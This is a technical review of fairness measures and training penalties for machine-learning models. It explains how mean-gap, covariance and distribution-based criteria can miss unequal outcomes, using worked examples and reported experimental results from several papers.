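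The simulation had 1,000 people in two groups, each with a characteristic Z between −1 and 1. Apart from random noise, the outcome was 3Z² in group 0 and 3Z² + 1 − 5Z³ in group 1. Members of group 1 with Z close to −1 therefore have outcomes near 9, while nobody in group 0 has an outcome above 3.

Centorrino and colleagues imposed equal average predictions in two ways. They either fitted a model freely and then replaced it with the nearest model that had equal averages, or searched only among models with equal averages. The second method gave the two groups very similar distributions of predictions. The first equalized the averages by penalizing members of group 1 with low values of Z, who had the highest outcomes, and left the distributions substantially different.

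This example illustrates the problem but does not rank the two methods. Centorrino and colleagues compared plotted curves for a single simulated sample, using predictions for the same people they had used to fit the models. When they instead required predictions not to depend on group among people with the same Z, replacing the free model worked better. But both models met the equal-averages requirement, so a tester who checked only averages could not have told them apart.

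### A Wasserstein test that compares averages

Li and colleagues also use a Wasserstein distance in their statistical test for regression models. While ABCC measures the distance between the two groups' predictions, they measure the distance from the data to the nearest data set on which the model would count as fair. They allow changes to people's features and outcomes but not to their group, and they reject the hypothesis that the model is fair if the required change is larger than chance would explain.

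What the test can detect depends on what counts as fair. Li and colleagues distinguish criteria that compare expectations from criteria that compare distributions, and built the test for expectations. For a linear model and the criterion of equal means, they derive an exact formula, which simplifies to

test statistic = p₀p₁ × (mean gap)² / (sum of the squared coefficients),

where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the data. The formula contains nothing about the shape of either distribution. If a linear model had produced the scores in the lending example, where both groups average 0.5, the statistic would be exactly zero however many copies of the data the tester added.

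Li and colleagues' test performs well as a test of equal means. They used simulated data to compare it with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels repeatedly to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce. Their test wrongly rejected fair models less often and took 2.66 seconds on average, compared with 35.92 for permutation tests. Permutation tests were slightly better at detecting small gaps and gaps in small samples, but the two had equal power in samples of more than about 130 people.

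They then applied it to six models that predict the final grades of Portuguese secondary school students on a scale of 0 to 20. The average predictions for girls and boys differed significantly in all six models for grades in Portuguese, and in none for grades in mathematics. Any difference in the mathematics averages was too small to detect, but a model could still pass if its predictions were too high for strong girls and too low for weak ones. A significant difference can also be small, and one of those in Portuguese was just 0.07 of a grade point.

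In a second application, they found highly significant differences in average predicted house prices between more and less polluted areas of Boston, whichever pollution threshold they used to separate the areas. As with demographic parity, even a perfect model would fail this test if houses in polluted areas were cheaper on average.

### A penalty on whole distributions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, do what Han and colleagues left for later and train classifiers with a penalty on the difference between whole distributions. If p and q are the density curves of the two groups' scores, the penalty is their Cauchy-Schwarz divergence,

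D = −log [ (∫pq)² / (∫p² × ∫q²) ],

which is zero only if the curves are identical. To estimate it from data, Liu and colleagues compare people in pairs. Two people with scores x and x′ have a similarity of e^(−(x − x′)²/2σ²), which is 1 if their scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the scores move apart. The estimate is

log(average similarity within group A) + log(average similarity within group B) − 2 log(average similarity between the groups).

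The penalty is large when people resemble members of their own group more than members of the other. In the lending example, the mean gap is zero, but the penalty is about 1.06 if σ is 0.1.

The penalty depends heavily on the width σ. With σ at 1, the same scores give a penalty of only 0.0008. When σ is much larger than the spread of the scores, the formula reduces approximately to (mean gap)²/σ², so differences can cancel again. Liu and colleagues avoid this by setting σ from the median distance between data points, a common method that keeps σ on the same scale as the data.

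Their theoretical argument for the penalty is less convincing. They prove that for bell-shaped distributions the penalty is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and call this a tighter bound. But a smaller number is not necessarily a better measure of unfairness. For example, the mean gap is never larger than ABCC, and it is smaller exactly when it leaves out some of the difference between the groups' distributions.

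The experiments are stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues used four tabular data sets and one of celebrity photographs, with ten random splits of each. On the ACS income data with gender as the group, the penalty reduced the demographic parity gap from 10.26 to 0.77 points, while accuracy fell only from 82.0 to 81.9 per cent. On the photographs, the gap between men and women fell from 51.66 to 0.98 points, but accuracy fell from 78 to 65 per cent. These gaps again compare one average per group, so they can't confirm that the distributions match. Liu and colleagues rely instead on plots of the density curves, which overlap more under their penalty than under the others they tried.

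### Identical distributions with opposite errors

ABPC, ABCC and the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty all compare the groups' predictions without using the true outcome. All three are therefore zero in the earlier example of a model that predicts outcomes of 20, 40, 60 and 80 correctly for group A but in reverse order for group B. If the outcomes are patients' needs for care, a hospital that helps everyone with a predicted need of 60 or more will help the two patients in group A who need it most and the two in group B who need it least.

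Steinberg and colleagues simulated a less extreme case with 1,000 people. Predictions had the same distribution in both groups, but the true outcomes were higher in one group. They scored the model on scales from 0 (fair) to 1 (as unfair as possible), based on how well a classifier could guess people's group. The model scored about 0 for demographic parity and 0.84 for equalized odds.

The results of Liu and colleagues show that this matters in real data. Besides the demographic parity gap, they measured the equal opportunity gap, which is the difference between the groups' true positive rates and so covers half of equalized odds. On the Adult data with gender as the group, the gaps in percentage points were:

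| Fairness penalty | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.52 | 8.43 |
| Mean gap | 1.29 | 20.15 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 2.77 | 10.42 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz divergence | 2.42 | 2.27 |

The mean-gap penalty nearly eliminated the demographic parity gap but more than doubled the equal opportunity gap. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty reduced both. Its formula doesn't guarantee this, since the penalty would be zero for the two groups of patients. Comparing whole distributions can't be the full explanation, because the Kullback-Leibler penalty also compares them, and the equal opportunity gap was larger with it than with no penalty.

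A more direct approach is to include the true outcome in the penalty. On the ACS income data, Liu and colleagues also tried penalizing the gap in average predictions only among people with high incomes. The equal opportunity gap between men and women fell to 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 under the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, but the demographic parity gap was 6.32 points instead of 0.77.

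## Classifiers that satisfy a covariance constraint but accept groups at different rates

Predicted probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much one person can change a group's average. An older constraint for classifiers averages a quantity with no upper limit, so a few extreme cases can offset many ordinary ones. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) proposed it for classifiers that draw a boundary between the people they accept and the people they reject, such as logistic regression.

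### Covariance between group and distance

Zafar and colleagues wanted classifiers that satisfy the "80 per cent rule", which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports. It requires one group's acceptance rate to be at least 80 per cent of the other's. But acceptance rates are awkward to train on because they change only in jumps, when the decision boundary passes someone. An algorithm that improves a model in small steps therefore gets little guidance from them, and constraining them directly means the training problem is no longer convex.

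Zafar and colleagues replaced the accept-or-reject decision with a person's signed distance from the boundary, d, which is positive for people the classifier accepts and negative for people it rejects. In a linear classifier, d is a weighted sum of the person's features plus a constant, the intercept (strictly, this is a multiple of the geometric distance). In logistic regression it is also the log-odds, so a d of +1 corresponds to a probability of 73 per cent and a d of +3 to 95 per cent. If z is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other, and z̄ is the average of z, the constraint is

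−c ≤ (1/N) × Σ (z − z̄) × d ≤ c.

The sum divided by N is the covariance between group and distance. For two groups it is just a rescaled mean gap. Let p be the share of people with z = 1, and let m₁ and m₀ be the two groups' average distances. Then

covariance = (mean of zd) − (mean of z)(mean of d)
= p m₁ − p [p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀]
= p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

Zero covariance therefore requires only that the groups have equal average distances. When the limit c is above zero, the factor p(1 − p) affects how far apart those averages can be. With groups of equal size, a limit of c allows a gap of up to 4c between the group averages. In the Bank data that Zafar and colleagues used, one age group has 1,978 of the 41,188 clients, so the same limit allows a gap of about 22c.

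The covariance is a linear function of the classifier's coefficients, so adding the constraint keeps the training problem convex. An algorithm can therefore reliably find the best solution. The classifier uses people's groups only during training, so it never treats two people with the same features differently because of their group. Zafar and colleagues also reversed the problem by minimizing the covariance while limiting the loss of accuracy, for employers who can justify some disparity by business necessity.

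In their experiments on the Adult and Bank data, classifiers with lower covariance had more equal acceptance rates, a relation they acknowledge is "only empirically observed". Zero covariance would guarantee equal acceptance rates if the two groups' distances had distributions of the same shape, because equal averages would then make the distributions identical.

### One extreme case offsets three ordinary ones

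Suppose four people in group A have distances of +1, +1, +1 and −3, and four in group B have −1, −1, −1 and +3. The average distance is zero in both groups, so the covariance is zero. But the classifier accepts 75 per cent of group A and 25 per cent of group B. The ratio of the acceptance rates is 33 per cent, far below the 80 per cent the rule requires.

The decision depends only on the sign of the distance, while the covariance also depends on its size. The person at −3 is one rejected applicant, as a person at −1 would be, but offsets three accepted applicants in the average.

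Equal acceptance rates don't guarantee zero covariance either, although Zafar and colleagues say that equal rates imply approximately zero covariance in large samples. If one group has distances of +3 and −1 and the other has +1 and −1, the classifier accepts half of each group, but the average distances are 1 and 0, so the covariance isn't zero.

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, studied the covariance constraint as one of several relaxations, which are easier quantities that an algorithm optimizes in place of the fairness criterion that is wanted. They prove that it ignores the intercept. Adding a constant b to everyone's distance adds b × Σ(z − z̄) to the sum, and Σ(z − z̄) is always zero. In the eight-person example, all of these classifiers satisfy the constraint perfectly:

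| Added to every distance | Group A accepted | Group B accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0% | 25% |
| 0 | 75% | 25% |
| +2 | 75% | 100% |
| +4 | 100% | 100% |

The intercept determines how many people the classifier accepts, and training sets it to whatever value gives the best accuracy. Lohaus and colleagues illustrate this with 600 synthetic data points. They trained a linear classifier under the constraint and then shifted its boundary without rotating it. The covariance stayed the same, but the gap in acceptance rates changed.

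### Flexible models and the fairness setting

The problem gets worse when a model can change a few people's distances without affecting everyone else's. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 people from the Adult data, using a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compares each person with training examples and can produce a very intricate boundary. They varied the limit on the mean gap in distances and the strength of the regularization that keeps the model simple. Tightening the fairness limit reduced the acceptance gap only when regularization was strong, and had no effect when it was weak.

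They argue that a flexible model can satisfy the constraint by changing how far a few selected people are from the decision boundary. This reduces accuracy only slightly and changes few decisions, so the gap in acceptance rates stays large.

They then compared methods on six data sets, requiring perfect fairness and repeating each experiment ten times. The table shows some of their results on test data. The groups are based on sex in the first three data sets and on race in Communities and Crime. SearchFair is their own method.

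| Data and model | Method | Mean gap in distances | Acceptance gap | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA, linear | No constraint | 0.51 | 25 points | 16% |
| | Covariance | 0.02 | 21 points | 16% |
| | SearchFair | 0.42 | 2 points | 19% |
| Adult, RBF | No constraint | 0.52 | 21 points | 18% |
| | Covariance | 0.02 | 20 points | 18% |
| | SearchFair | 0.02 | 1 point | 24% |
| Dutch census, RBF | No constraint | 0.50 | 16 points | 19% |
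| | Covariance | 0.07 | 13 points | 20% |
| | SearchFair | 0.03 | 2 points | 23% |
| Communities and Crime, RBF | No constraint | 2.64 | 67 points | 14% |
| | Covariance | 0.22 | 45 points | 20% |
| | SearchFair | 0.06 | 2 points | 32% |

On CelebA, where the task is to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph is smiling, the covariance constraint removed 96 per cent of the mean gap but only 16 per cent of the acceptance gap. SearchFair left a mean gap of 0.42 but nearly equal acceptance rates, so a tester who looked only at the covariance would rank the two fair methods in the wrong order. This model was linear, so flexibility isn't the only cause of the mismatch between the two gaps.

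The constraint did better with linear models on some of the other data sets. On the Dutch census, it cut the acceptance gap from 17 points to 3, about as much as SearchFair did. On German Credit, the smallest data set, the gap started at only about 5 points, and none of the methods clearly reduced it.

### Guarantees that say too little

Lohaus and colleagues also examined two attempts to guarantee that a relaxation works. In one of them, Donini and colleagues (2018) proposed a similar linear constraint and proved that the acceptance gap is at most the relaxed gap plus a correction, which depends on how much people's distances differ from +1 or −1 on average. The correction is not convex, so their method does not control it during training. They check it after training, when they could measure the acceptance gap directly.

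In 2019, Wu, Zhang and Wu instead replaced the jump from reject to accept with two smooth curves, one above it and one below. They showed how to set limits on the resulting measures that keep the acceptance gap within a chosen range. In the synthetic example of Lohaus and colleagues, no classifier could meet those limits for any symmetric range of up to 1.13 in either direction. An acceptance gap can never exceed 1, so the symmetric ranges wide enough to have a solution did not restrict the gap.

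### Searching with the real acceptance gap

SearchFair still uses a convex relaxation, but only to steer the training. It minimizes

prediction error + λ × relaxed gap + β × size of the coefficients,

where the relaxed gap keeps its sign. If the classifier favours group A when λ is zero, raising λ gradually shifts the advantage to group B. Lohaus and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the true acceptance gap changes continuously with λ. If it is positive at one value of λ and negative at another, it must therefore be exactly zero somewhere in between. SearchFair looks for that point by repeatedly halving the interval, usually starting from 0 and 1, and measures the actual acceptance gap at each step.

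The guarantee applies to the gap in the whole population, but the method measures the gap in a sample, so some sampling error remains. The guarantee also does not cover accuracy. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair by this measure, and on Adult it would be wrong 24 per cent of the time, the same as SearchFair. On Communities and Crime, SearchFair was wrong 32 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for a constant answer. The results on CelebA and the Dutch census are more useful, since a constant answer there would be wrong 48 per cent of the time.

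A method by Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, which doesn't require the problem to be convex, did about as well as SearchFair. The covariance constraint could also do much better with different tuning. In the main experiments, Lohaus and colleagues chose each model's settings for accuracy alone. When they also considered the measured acceptance gap, the linear relaxations matched SearchFair on most data sets, though they still failed on CelebA with a linear model. They object that it is then unclear whether the relaxation or the tuning made the classifier fair. This may not matter much to someone who only needs a fair classifier, but the covariance constraint alone was not enough.

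### Limiting how much one person can count

*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) analyses what happens when a smooth function φ(d), called a surrogate, replaces the accept-or-reject decision. The covariance constraint corresponds to φ(d) = d. Yao, Zhou and colleagues subtract φ(d) from each person's decision (1 for accept, 0 for reject) and average the results within each group. The difference between the two averages is the "surrogate-fairness gap", the part of the acceptance gap that the surrogate misses. In the eight-person example, the averages are 0.75 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so the surrogate misses the whole acceptance gap of 0.5.

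They attribute much of the problem to people very far from the decision boundary. In logistic regression models, such people made up 7.6 per cent of the Adult data, 5.1 per cent of COMPAS and 0.8 per cent of Bank, and the models accepted nearly all of them. In 2019, Zafar and colleagues gave their own example of such people making the constraint work badly.

As a remedy, Yao and colleagues propose a surrogate that stays between 0 and 1:

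G(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−wd)).

The larger w is, the more closely G resembles the actual decision. In logistic regression, G equals the predicted probability when w is 1, so the surrogate measures the gap in mean predicted probability. For the eight people, the surrogate is 0.12 when w is 1 and 0.47 when w is 4, close to the true acceptance gap of 0.5. A very large w makes training difficult because the curve becomes almost flat except near the boundary, so Yao and colleagues choose w from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 according to the acceptance gap on validation data.

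They also state that the acceptance gap is at most ε/2 + γ if the surrogate gap is at most ε and G, calculated from the unsigned distance, is at least 1 − γ for everyone. This bound is too small. For the eight people with w at 16, γ is about one ten-millionth and both gaps are 0.5, twice the stated bound. The proof treats G as zero at the boundary, where it is 0.5. A bound of ε + 2γ holds, and it still supports their main point that the surrogate becomes reliable when G is close to 0 or 1 for everyone.

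Their experiments used linear classifiers:

| Data | Constraint or penalty | Accuracy | Acceptance gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | None | 83.8% | 18.2 points |
| | Distance (covariance) | 81.0% | 6.0 points |
| | G with w = 1 | 80.2% | 3.3 points |
| | G with chosen w | 80.5% | 2.9 points |
| Bank | None | 91.0% | 19.2 points |
| | Distance (covariance) | 89.2% | 3.7 points |
| | G with w = 1 | 88.9% | 2.1 points |
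| | G with chosen w | 88.9% | 1.4 points |
| COMPAS | None | 66.6% | 28.1 points |
| | Distance (covariance) | 63.6% | 3.9 points |
| | G with w = 1 | 62.9% | 3.4 points |
| | G with chosen w | 62.7% | 3.0 points |

The covariance method removed at least two thirds of the acceptance gap in each case, so it is useful with simple models. Limiting the surrogate to values between 0 and 1 reduced the gap further on Adult, but on Bank and COMPAS the differences between surrogates were smaller than the variation between runs. Most of the improvement on Adult came from setting w to 1, which penalizes the mean gap in probabilities. That kind of penalty left most of the acceptance gap on Adult in place for Han and colleagues' neural networks. Neural networks' greater flexibility may explain the difference, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

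Yao and colleagues' second proposal multiplies one group's surrogate by a factor and adjusts the factor during training until the surrogate gap matches the measured acceptance gap. With the distance surrogate, this slightly reduced the acceptance gap on all three data sets, for example from 6.0 to 5.3 points on Adult. With G, it increased the gap on Adult from 2.9 to 3.7 points.

### Covariance penalties in 2026

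Researchers still use covariance to train fair models. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, consider data without group labels. They estimate each person's probability of belonging to each group from other features, then remove the part of the predictors that is linearly related to those estimates. For yes/no outcomes, they then penalize the covariance between estimated membership and the predicted probability of a yes.

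Because Lin and Booth use probabilities instead of distances, no one person can affect the penalty much. But the penalty still compares only averages. In the earlier lending example, both groups average 0.5 and their acceptance rates differ by 80 points, yet the covariance is zero if the estimates identify the groups correctly. Lin and Booth write that small values of their measure indicate more similar predictions across groups, but this is true only of the average predictions. For numerical outcomes, they limit the share of variation in predictions that estimated membership explains in a linear regression. If the estimates are correct, setting that limit to zero again requires only equal averages.

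In *FairITR*, Chen, Qian and Chen (2026) use a covariance penalty to train treatment rules, which recommend one of several options for each person, such as a drug or a marketing email. A neural network produces one output fewer than there are options, and a fixed formula converts the outputs into a score for each option. The penalty is the squared covariance between group and each output, averaged over the outputs. Squaring stops one output's covariance from offsetting another's, but different people's values can still offset one another within each output. Chen and colleagues themselves state the identity between covariance and the mean gap, and they present the penalty as a way to stabilize a second method.

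That second method is an adversary, a separate model trained to predict people's group from the last hidden layer of the neural network, while the network learns to make that prediction harder. Chen and colleagues prove that at the best possible solution the hidden layer has the same distribution in both groups, so every recommendation based on it is independent of group. In theory this avoids the problem with averages. An adversary that could use any pattern in the data would easily separate the groups in the eight-person example, because distances of +1 and −3 occur only in group A, and −1 and +3 only in group B.

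The adversary in their experiments, however, is a linear classifier. Chen and colleagues train it with the same loss as logistic regression, which gives every feature a coefficient of zero when the groups have the same average on every feature. It would therefore predict group membership from the eight distances no better than chance. The adversary imposes more conditions than the covariance penalty, since it compares averages for 32 or 64 hidden units instead of one to three outputs, but differences can cancel in each of those averages too.

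Better evidence comes from how Chen and colleagues test the finished rules. They measure the actual difference between the groups' treatment rates, adding up the absolute gaps for all the options and halving the total. The result is 0 if the rates are equal and 1 if the groups never receive the same treatment. They compared FairITR with methods that ignore fairness, including two closely related ones, OML for two options and MOML for more:

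| Data | Options | Groups by | OML or MOML | FairITR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,735 critically ill patients | Heart catheter or not | Private insurance | 0.099 | 0.012 |
| 64,000 customers | Three marketing strategies | Past purchase of women's goods | 0.498 | 0.048 |
| 19,435 stroke patients | Four combinations of aspirin and heparin | National income | 0.224 | 0.037 |

On the customer and stroke data, the covariance penalty and the adversary each reduced the difference in treatment rates alone, and using both reduced it most. Together they lowered the average benefit of the recommendations by less than 1 per cent. On the customer data, strengthening the covariance penalty steadily reduced the difference to about 0.02 but lowered the benefit somewhat further. The penalty could still have missed a large difference in treatment rates if errors had offset each other, but the measured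 rates rule that out for these three data sets.

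## Pulling predictions towards the mean

The covariance and the mean gap are both in the units of the predictions, so a model can lower them by giving everyone more similar predictions, without changing who ranks above whom. Shrinkage means moving every prediction part of the way towards the overall mean prediction. If f is a person's prediction and m is the mean of all predictions, the new prediction is

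f′ = m + a(f − m),

where a lies between 0 and 1. At a = 1 nothing changes, and at a = 0 everyone gets m.

### What shrinkage does to each measure

If a group's average prediction is μ, shrinkage changes it to m + a(μ − m). The m cancels when we subtract one group's new average from the other's, so the mean gap is multiplied by a. The covariance is a fixed multiple of the mean gap, so it is also multiplied by a. ABCC is too, because it is the average distance that scores must move to make the two distributions match, and shrinkage multiplies every distance by a. Penalties that square the differences, such as those of Berk and colleagues, are multiplied by a², so halving the spread of the predictions removes three quarters of the penalty.

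Some measures do not change as long as a is above zero. Correlation divides the covariance by the standard deviation of the predictions, and both contain the factor a, so it cancels. The rank order stays the same, and so does ABPC, because one-to-one rescaling does not affect it. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty also stays the same if its width σ shrinks with the scores, as it does when σ is set from the median distance between them. At a = 0, all predictions are equal, ABPC drops to zero, and the correlation is undefined because its denominator is zero.

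Suppose a model predicts eight outcomes perfectly, and someone then shrinks the predictions with a = 0.2:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True outcomes and original predictions | 45, 55, 65, 75 | 25, 35, 45, 55 |
| Shrunk predictions | 49, 51, 53, 55 | 45, 47, 49, 51 |
| Errors after shrinkage | +4, −4, −12, −20 | +20, +12, +4, −4 |
| Mean residual after shrinkage | −8 | +8 |

The groups' average outcomes are 60 and 40, and the overall mean is 50. The fairness measures change as follows:

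| Measure | Before | After | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean gap | 20 | 4 | a |
| Covariance with group | 5 | 1 | a |
| ABCC, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 20 | 4 | a |
| Squared mean gap | 400 | 16 | a² |
| Correlation with group | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| ABPC, without smoothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap in mean residuals | 0 | 16 | |

Pulling the predictions towards the mean cuts the mean gap by 80 per cent, but an employer who hires the top half still picks the same four people, three from group A and one from group B.

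The gap in mean residuals gets worse because it equals the gap in predictions minus the gap in outcomes, here 4 − 20 = −16. A tester who checks both gaps would notice the shrinkage, but only because the groups have different average outcomes. If both groups had outcomes of 20, 40, 60 and 80, the same shrinkage would produce errors of +24, +8, −8 and −24 in each. Predictions would be too high for low outcomes and too low for high ones, and the mean residual would be zero in both groups.

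These errors offset each other within a group, but they are the same for both groups at any given outcome. In the table, both people with an outcome of 45 get a prediction of 49, and both people with 55 get 51, so equalized odds still holds. It fails when a model shrinks one group's predictions more than the other's, which can easily happen if its features are less informative about that group. Suppose both groups have outcomes of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the model predicts group B perfectly but shrinks group A's predictions halfway to the mean. The conditional gaps are then +15, +5, −5 and −15. They average to zero, so the mean gap doesn't detect them.

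### Shrinking everyone or shifting each group

Another method reduces the mean gap with less error than shrinkage. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* adds a final layer to a neural network that replaces each batch of predictions with the closest batch that meets a fairness constraint. If the constraint limits the mean gap and closeness means squared distance, the layer shifts every prediction in a group by the same amount. For the eight people, subtracting 8 from group A's predictions and adding 8 to group B's brings the mean gap to 4, as shrinkage did, but the mean squared error is 64 instead of 144.

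Shifting the groups also changes who gets hired. The top half now contains two people from each group, and the correlation between prediction and group falls from 0.67 to 0.18. But the two people with a true outcome of 55 now get predictions of 47 and 63, so equalized odds fails. The mean gap and the ABCC are both 4 either way.

A model can shift the groups separately only if its features reveal who belongs to which group. A linear model with a single feature has no such option and can only flatten its slope. Suppose that feature predicts the eight outcomes perfectly, and the training algorithm minimizes

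mean squared error + λ × (mean gap)² = 225(1 − a)² + 400λa²,

where 225 is the variance of the outcomes. The minimum is at a = 225 / (225 + 400λ). A penalty weight λ of 1 gives a = 0.36, and a weight of 2.25 gives the 0.2 of the example. As λ grows, a approaches zero without reaching it. With a penalty on the mean gap itself instead of its square, a would be exactly zero for any λ of 22.5 or more.

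### Models that converge to a constant

Any constant predictor minimizes all three of the penalties that Berk and colleagues propose, because if everyone gets the same prediction, the difference within every cross pair is zero. In training, they found that the models converged to the best constant predictor on all six data sets as the penalty weight grew, a result they describe as "perfectly fair but trivial". The penalties are also small for a perfect model, since they compare people with similar outcomes. Both an excellent model and a useless one can therefore have a small penalty, so the prediction error is needed to distinguish them.

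Shrinkage also affects how to read their "price of fairness", the factor by which prediction error rises when the penalty must fall to a given fraction of its original value. For an ordinary linear regression that explains a share R² of the variation in outcomes, shrinking the predictions by a factor a gives

price = 1 + (1 − a)² × R² / (1 − R²).

Cutting a squared penalty to a quarter requires a = 0.5. The price of fairness is then 1.25 for a model that explains half the variation, but only 1.03 for one that explains a tenth. A weak model has little accuracy to lose, so making it "fair" raises its error only slightly. Berk and colleagues acknowledge that linear models perform poorly on some of their data sets, which may account for some of the low prices they found.

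A signed penalty can push groups to opposite extremes instead of pulling all predictions towards a constant. Nakamoto and colleagues note that with extremely large weights on their signed penalty, the best solution predicts a probability of 0 for everyone in the reference group and 1 for everyone in the other groups. This happens because the penalty keeps falling as the groups move past equality.

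### An adversarially trained model on the Adult data

Besides the mean-gap penalty, Han and colleagues tried adversarial training on the Adult income data, in which an adversary is trained to predict people's group from the classifier's output. The mean gap between men and women fell from 25.93 to 0.56 percentage points, and the acceptance gap fell from 21.84 to 0.31.

But accuracy fell from 85.5 to 76.3 per cent. About three quarters of the people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less, so a classifier that rejects everyone is almost as accurate as the trained model. The most likely explanation for the tiny acceptance gap is that the trained model accepted hardly anyone from either group.

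ABPC, which has a maximum of 200 on this scale, averaged 87.92 over the ten runs, not far below the ordinary model's 98.62. Its standard deviation was 43.22, compared with 0.93 for the ordinary model. Such instability is expected when predictions are nearly constant, because each group's scores form a narrow spike and a tiny gap between the spikes can move ABPC most of the way from 0 to 200. Unstable training may also have contributed, since Chen and colleagues warn that adversarial methods often have trouble converging.

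Han and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is the better way to achieve demographic parity, partly because it had the lowest ABCC in all eight of their comparisons. On Adult with gender as the group, the low ABCC is weak evidence, because a constant predictor would have an ABCC of zero. Their results on the ACS income data are more convincing, because adversarial training cut ABPC between men and women from 14.74 to 2.54, while accuracy fell only from 81.8 to 78.4 per cent. Shrinkage alone can't lower ABPC unless the scores bunch together more tightly than the smoothing of the density curves can resolve.

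On Adult with race as the group, the mean-gap penalty lowered ABCC much more than ABPC. Partial shrinkage could also explain this result, but so could other changes to the scores.

### Should a fairness measure depend on scale?

One of Han and colleagues' two criteria for a fairness metric is that it must give the same value after any invertible rescaling of the predictions, because they think a change of scale should not make the same model look fairer. ABPC meets this criterion, but ABCC doesn't.

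Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023) take the opposite view in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*. They argue that rescaling can sometimes reduce discrimination, and that a measure should reflect this when it happens. Suppose an employer's bonuses rise by exactly $1,000 for every year of an employee's age. If the employer cuts this to $10 a year, age still determines the bonus completely, but it affects anyone's income far less.

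Giuliani and colleagues mainly study protected attributes that are numbers, such as age, and compare three measures. The simplest is the Disparate Impact Discrimination Index (DIDI), which adds up how far each group's average prediction is from the overall average:

DIDI = Σ |group mean − overall mean|, summed over the groups.

With two groups of any size, DIDI equals the gap between the group means. For the eight people, it is 10 + 10 = 20 before shrinkage and 2 + 2 = 4 after. To use DIDI for age, a tester must first sort people into age bands, and the result depends on where the bands are divided.

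The Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi coefficient (HGR) needs no bands. It is the highest correlation that anyone can obtain by transforming the attribute and the prediction with any two functions:

HGR = maximum over g and h of correlation(g(attribute), h(prediction)).

Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi (HGR) correlation is 0 only if the attribute and the prediction are independent, and 1 if some pair of transformations makes them identical. HGR can therefore detect relationships that averages miss, such as predictions that become more spread out with age while their mean stays the same. But correlation doesn't depend on scale, so HGR is 1 for both bonus formulas.

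Giuliani and colleagues propose Generalized Disparate Impact (GeDI) to fill that gap. A tester chooses a set of functions of the attribute, such as age and age squared, and uses them to predict the model's output in an ordinary regression. GeDI is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, leaving out the intercept. With the attribute itself as the only function,

GeDI = |covariance(attribute, prediction) / variance(attribute)|,

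which is the slope of a straight line. It is 1,000 for the first bonus formula and 10 for the second. For two groups coded 0 and 1, the slope is the mean gap again.

GeDI shares the mean gap's weaknesses as well as its sensitivity to scale. If equally large groups of people aged 20, 40 and 60 have average predictions of 70, 40 and 70, the slope is zero because the fall between 20 and 40 offsets the rise between 40 and 60. Adding age squared to the regression reveals the pattern, but GeDI then adds a coefficient per year to a coefficient per squared year, so measuring age in decades would change their relative weights. No choice of functions lets GeDI detect a difference between groups that differ only in the spread of their predictions. Giuliani and colleagues intend this, because they want a measure for cases where only the average prediction matters ethically.

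Their experiments also show that a model can reduce the mean gap without relying only on shrinking its predictions towards the mean. They trained random forests to predict violent crime in American communities, with race as a yes/no attribute. In new data, their constraint reduced the mean gap from 102 per cent to 28 per cent of the gap in actual crime rates, while R² fell from 0.63 to 0.52. Shrinking the predictions alone to get the same reduction would have lowered R² to about 0.30.

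### Finding dependence where there is none

HGR has the opposite fault to a signed average, because in a small sample it can be high even when two quantities are unrelated. If ten people all have different ages and the model assigns their scores at random, a transformation that converts each person's age into that person's score makes the correlation exactly 1. Practical versions of HGR must therefore restrict the transformations, and the result depends on which restrictions they use.

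In *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression*, Giuliani and Lombardi (2025) tested a version that uses neural networks as the transformations. Its estimates on the same data varied strongly between random seeds. On noisy points arranged in a circle, it overestimated the true coefficient, and its learned transformations did not give similar correlations on new points from the same source.

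To address this, they restrict the transformations to polynomials of a degree the tester chooses, which gives the same answer every time. In three benchmark data sets, degrees above about 3 added little. Overfitting remained a problem when they used HGR to train models on the crime data. They limited the coefficient to 0.3, and both versions met the limit in training. On new communities, however, the coefficient was 0.37 for the polynomial version and 0.46 for the neural version.

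GeDI can overfit in the same way if the tester includes many functions. In their 2023 experiments, Giuliani and colleagues used the percentage of black residents as the attribute and included its powers up to the fifth. Training reduced GeDI to between 18 and 27 per cent of the reference level in the original data, but on new communities it was between 55 and 109 per cent.

### Amounts and rankings

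Whether shrinkage reduces unfairness depends on how people use the predictions. If a prediction is itself an amount, such as a salary, its scale matters. If the eight predictions had been salaries in thousands of dollars, shrinkage would have cut the average pay gap from $20,000 to $4,000. It would also have cut one person's pay to $55,000 when their work merits $75,000, and a measure of average pay gaps doesn't count this loss against the model.

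Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, defend equal averages as a goal in such cases. Their example is salary recommendations, where an employer may want similar averages across demographic groups without requiring identical distributions. Making predictions fully independent of the protected attribute would also force the spread and extremes to match, which can reduce accuracy for no benefit if only the average matters. In a simulation, they gave a model one feature whose mean varied with the protected attribute and another whose variance did. One of their training methods made the model rely less on the first feature while still using the second.

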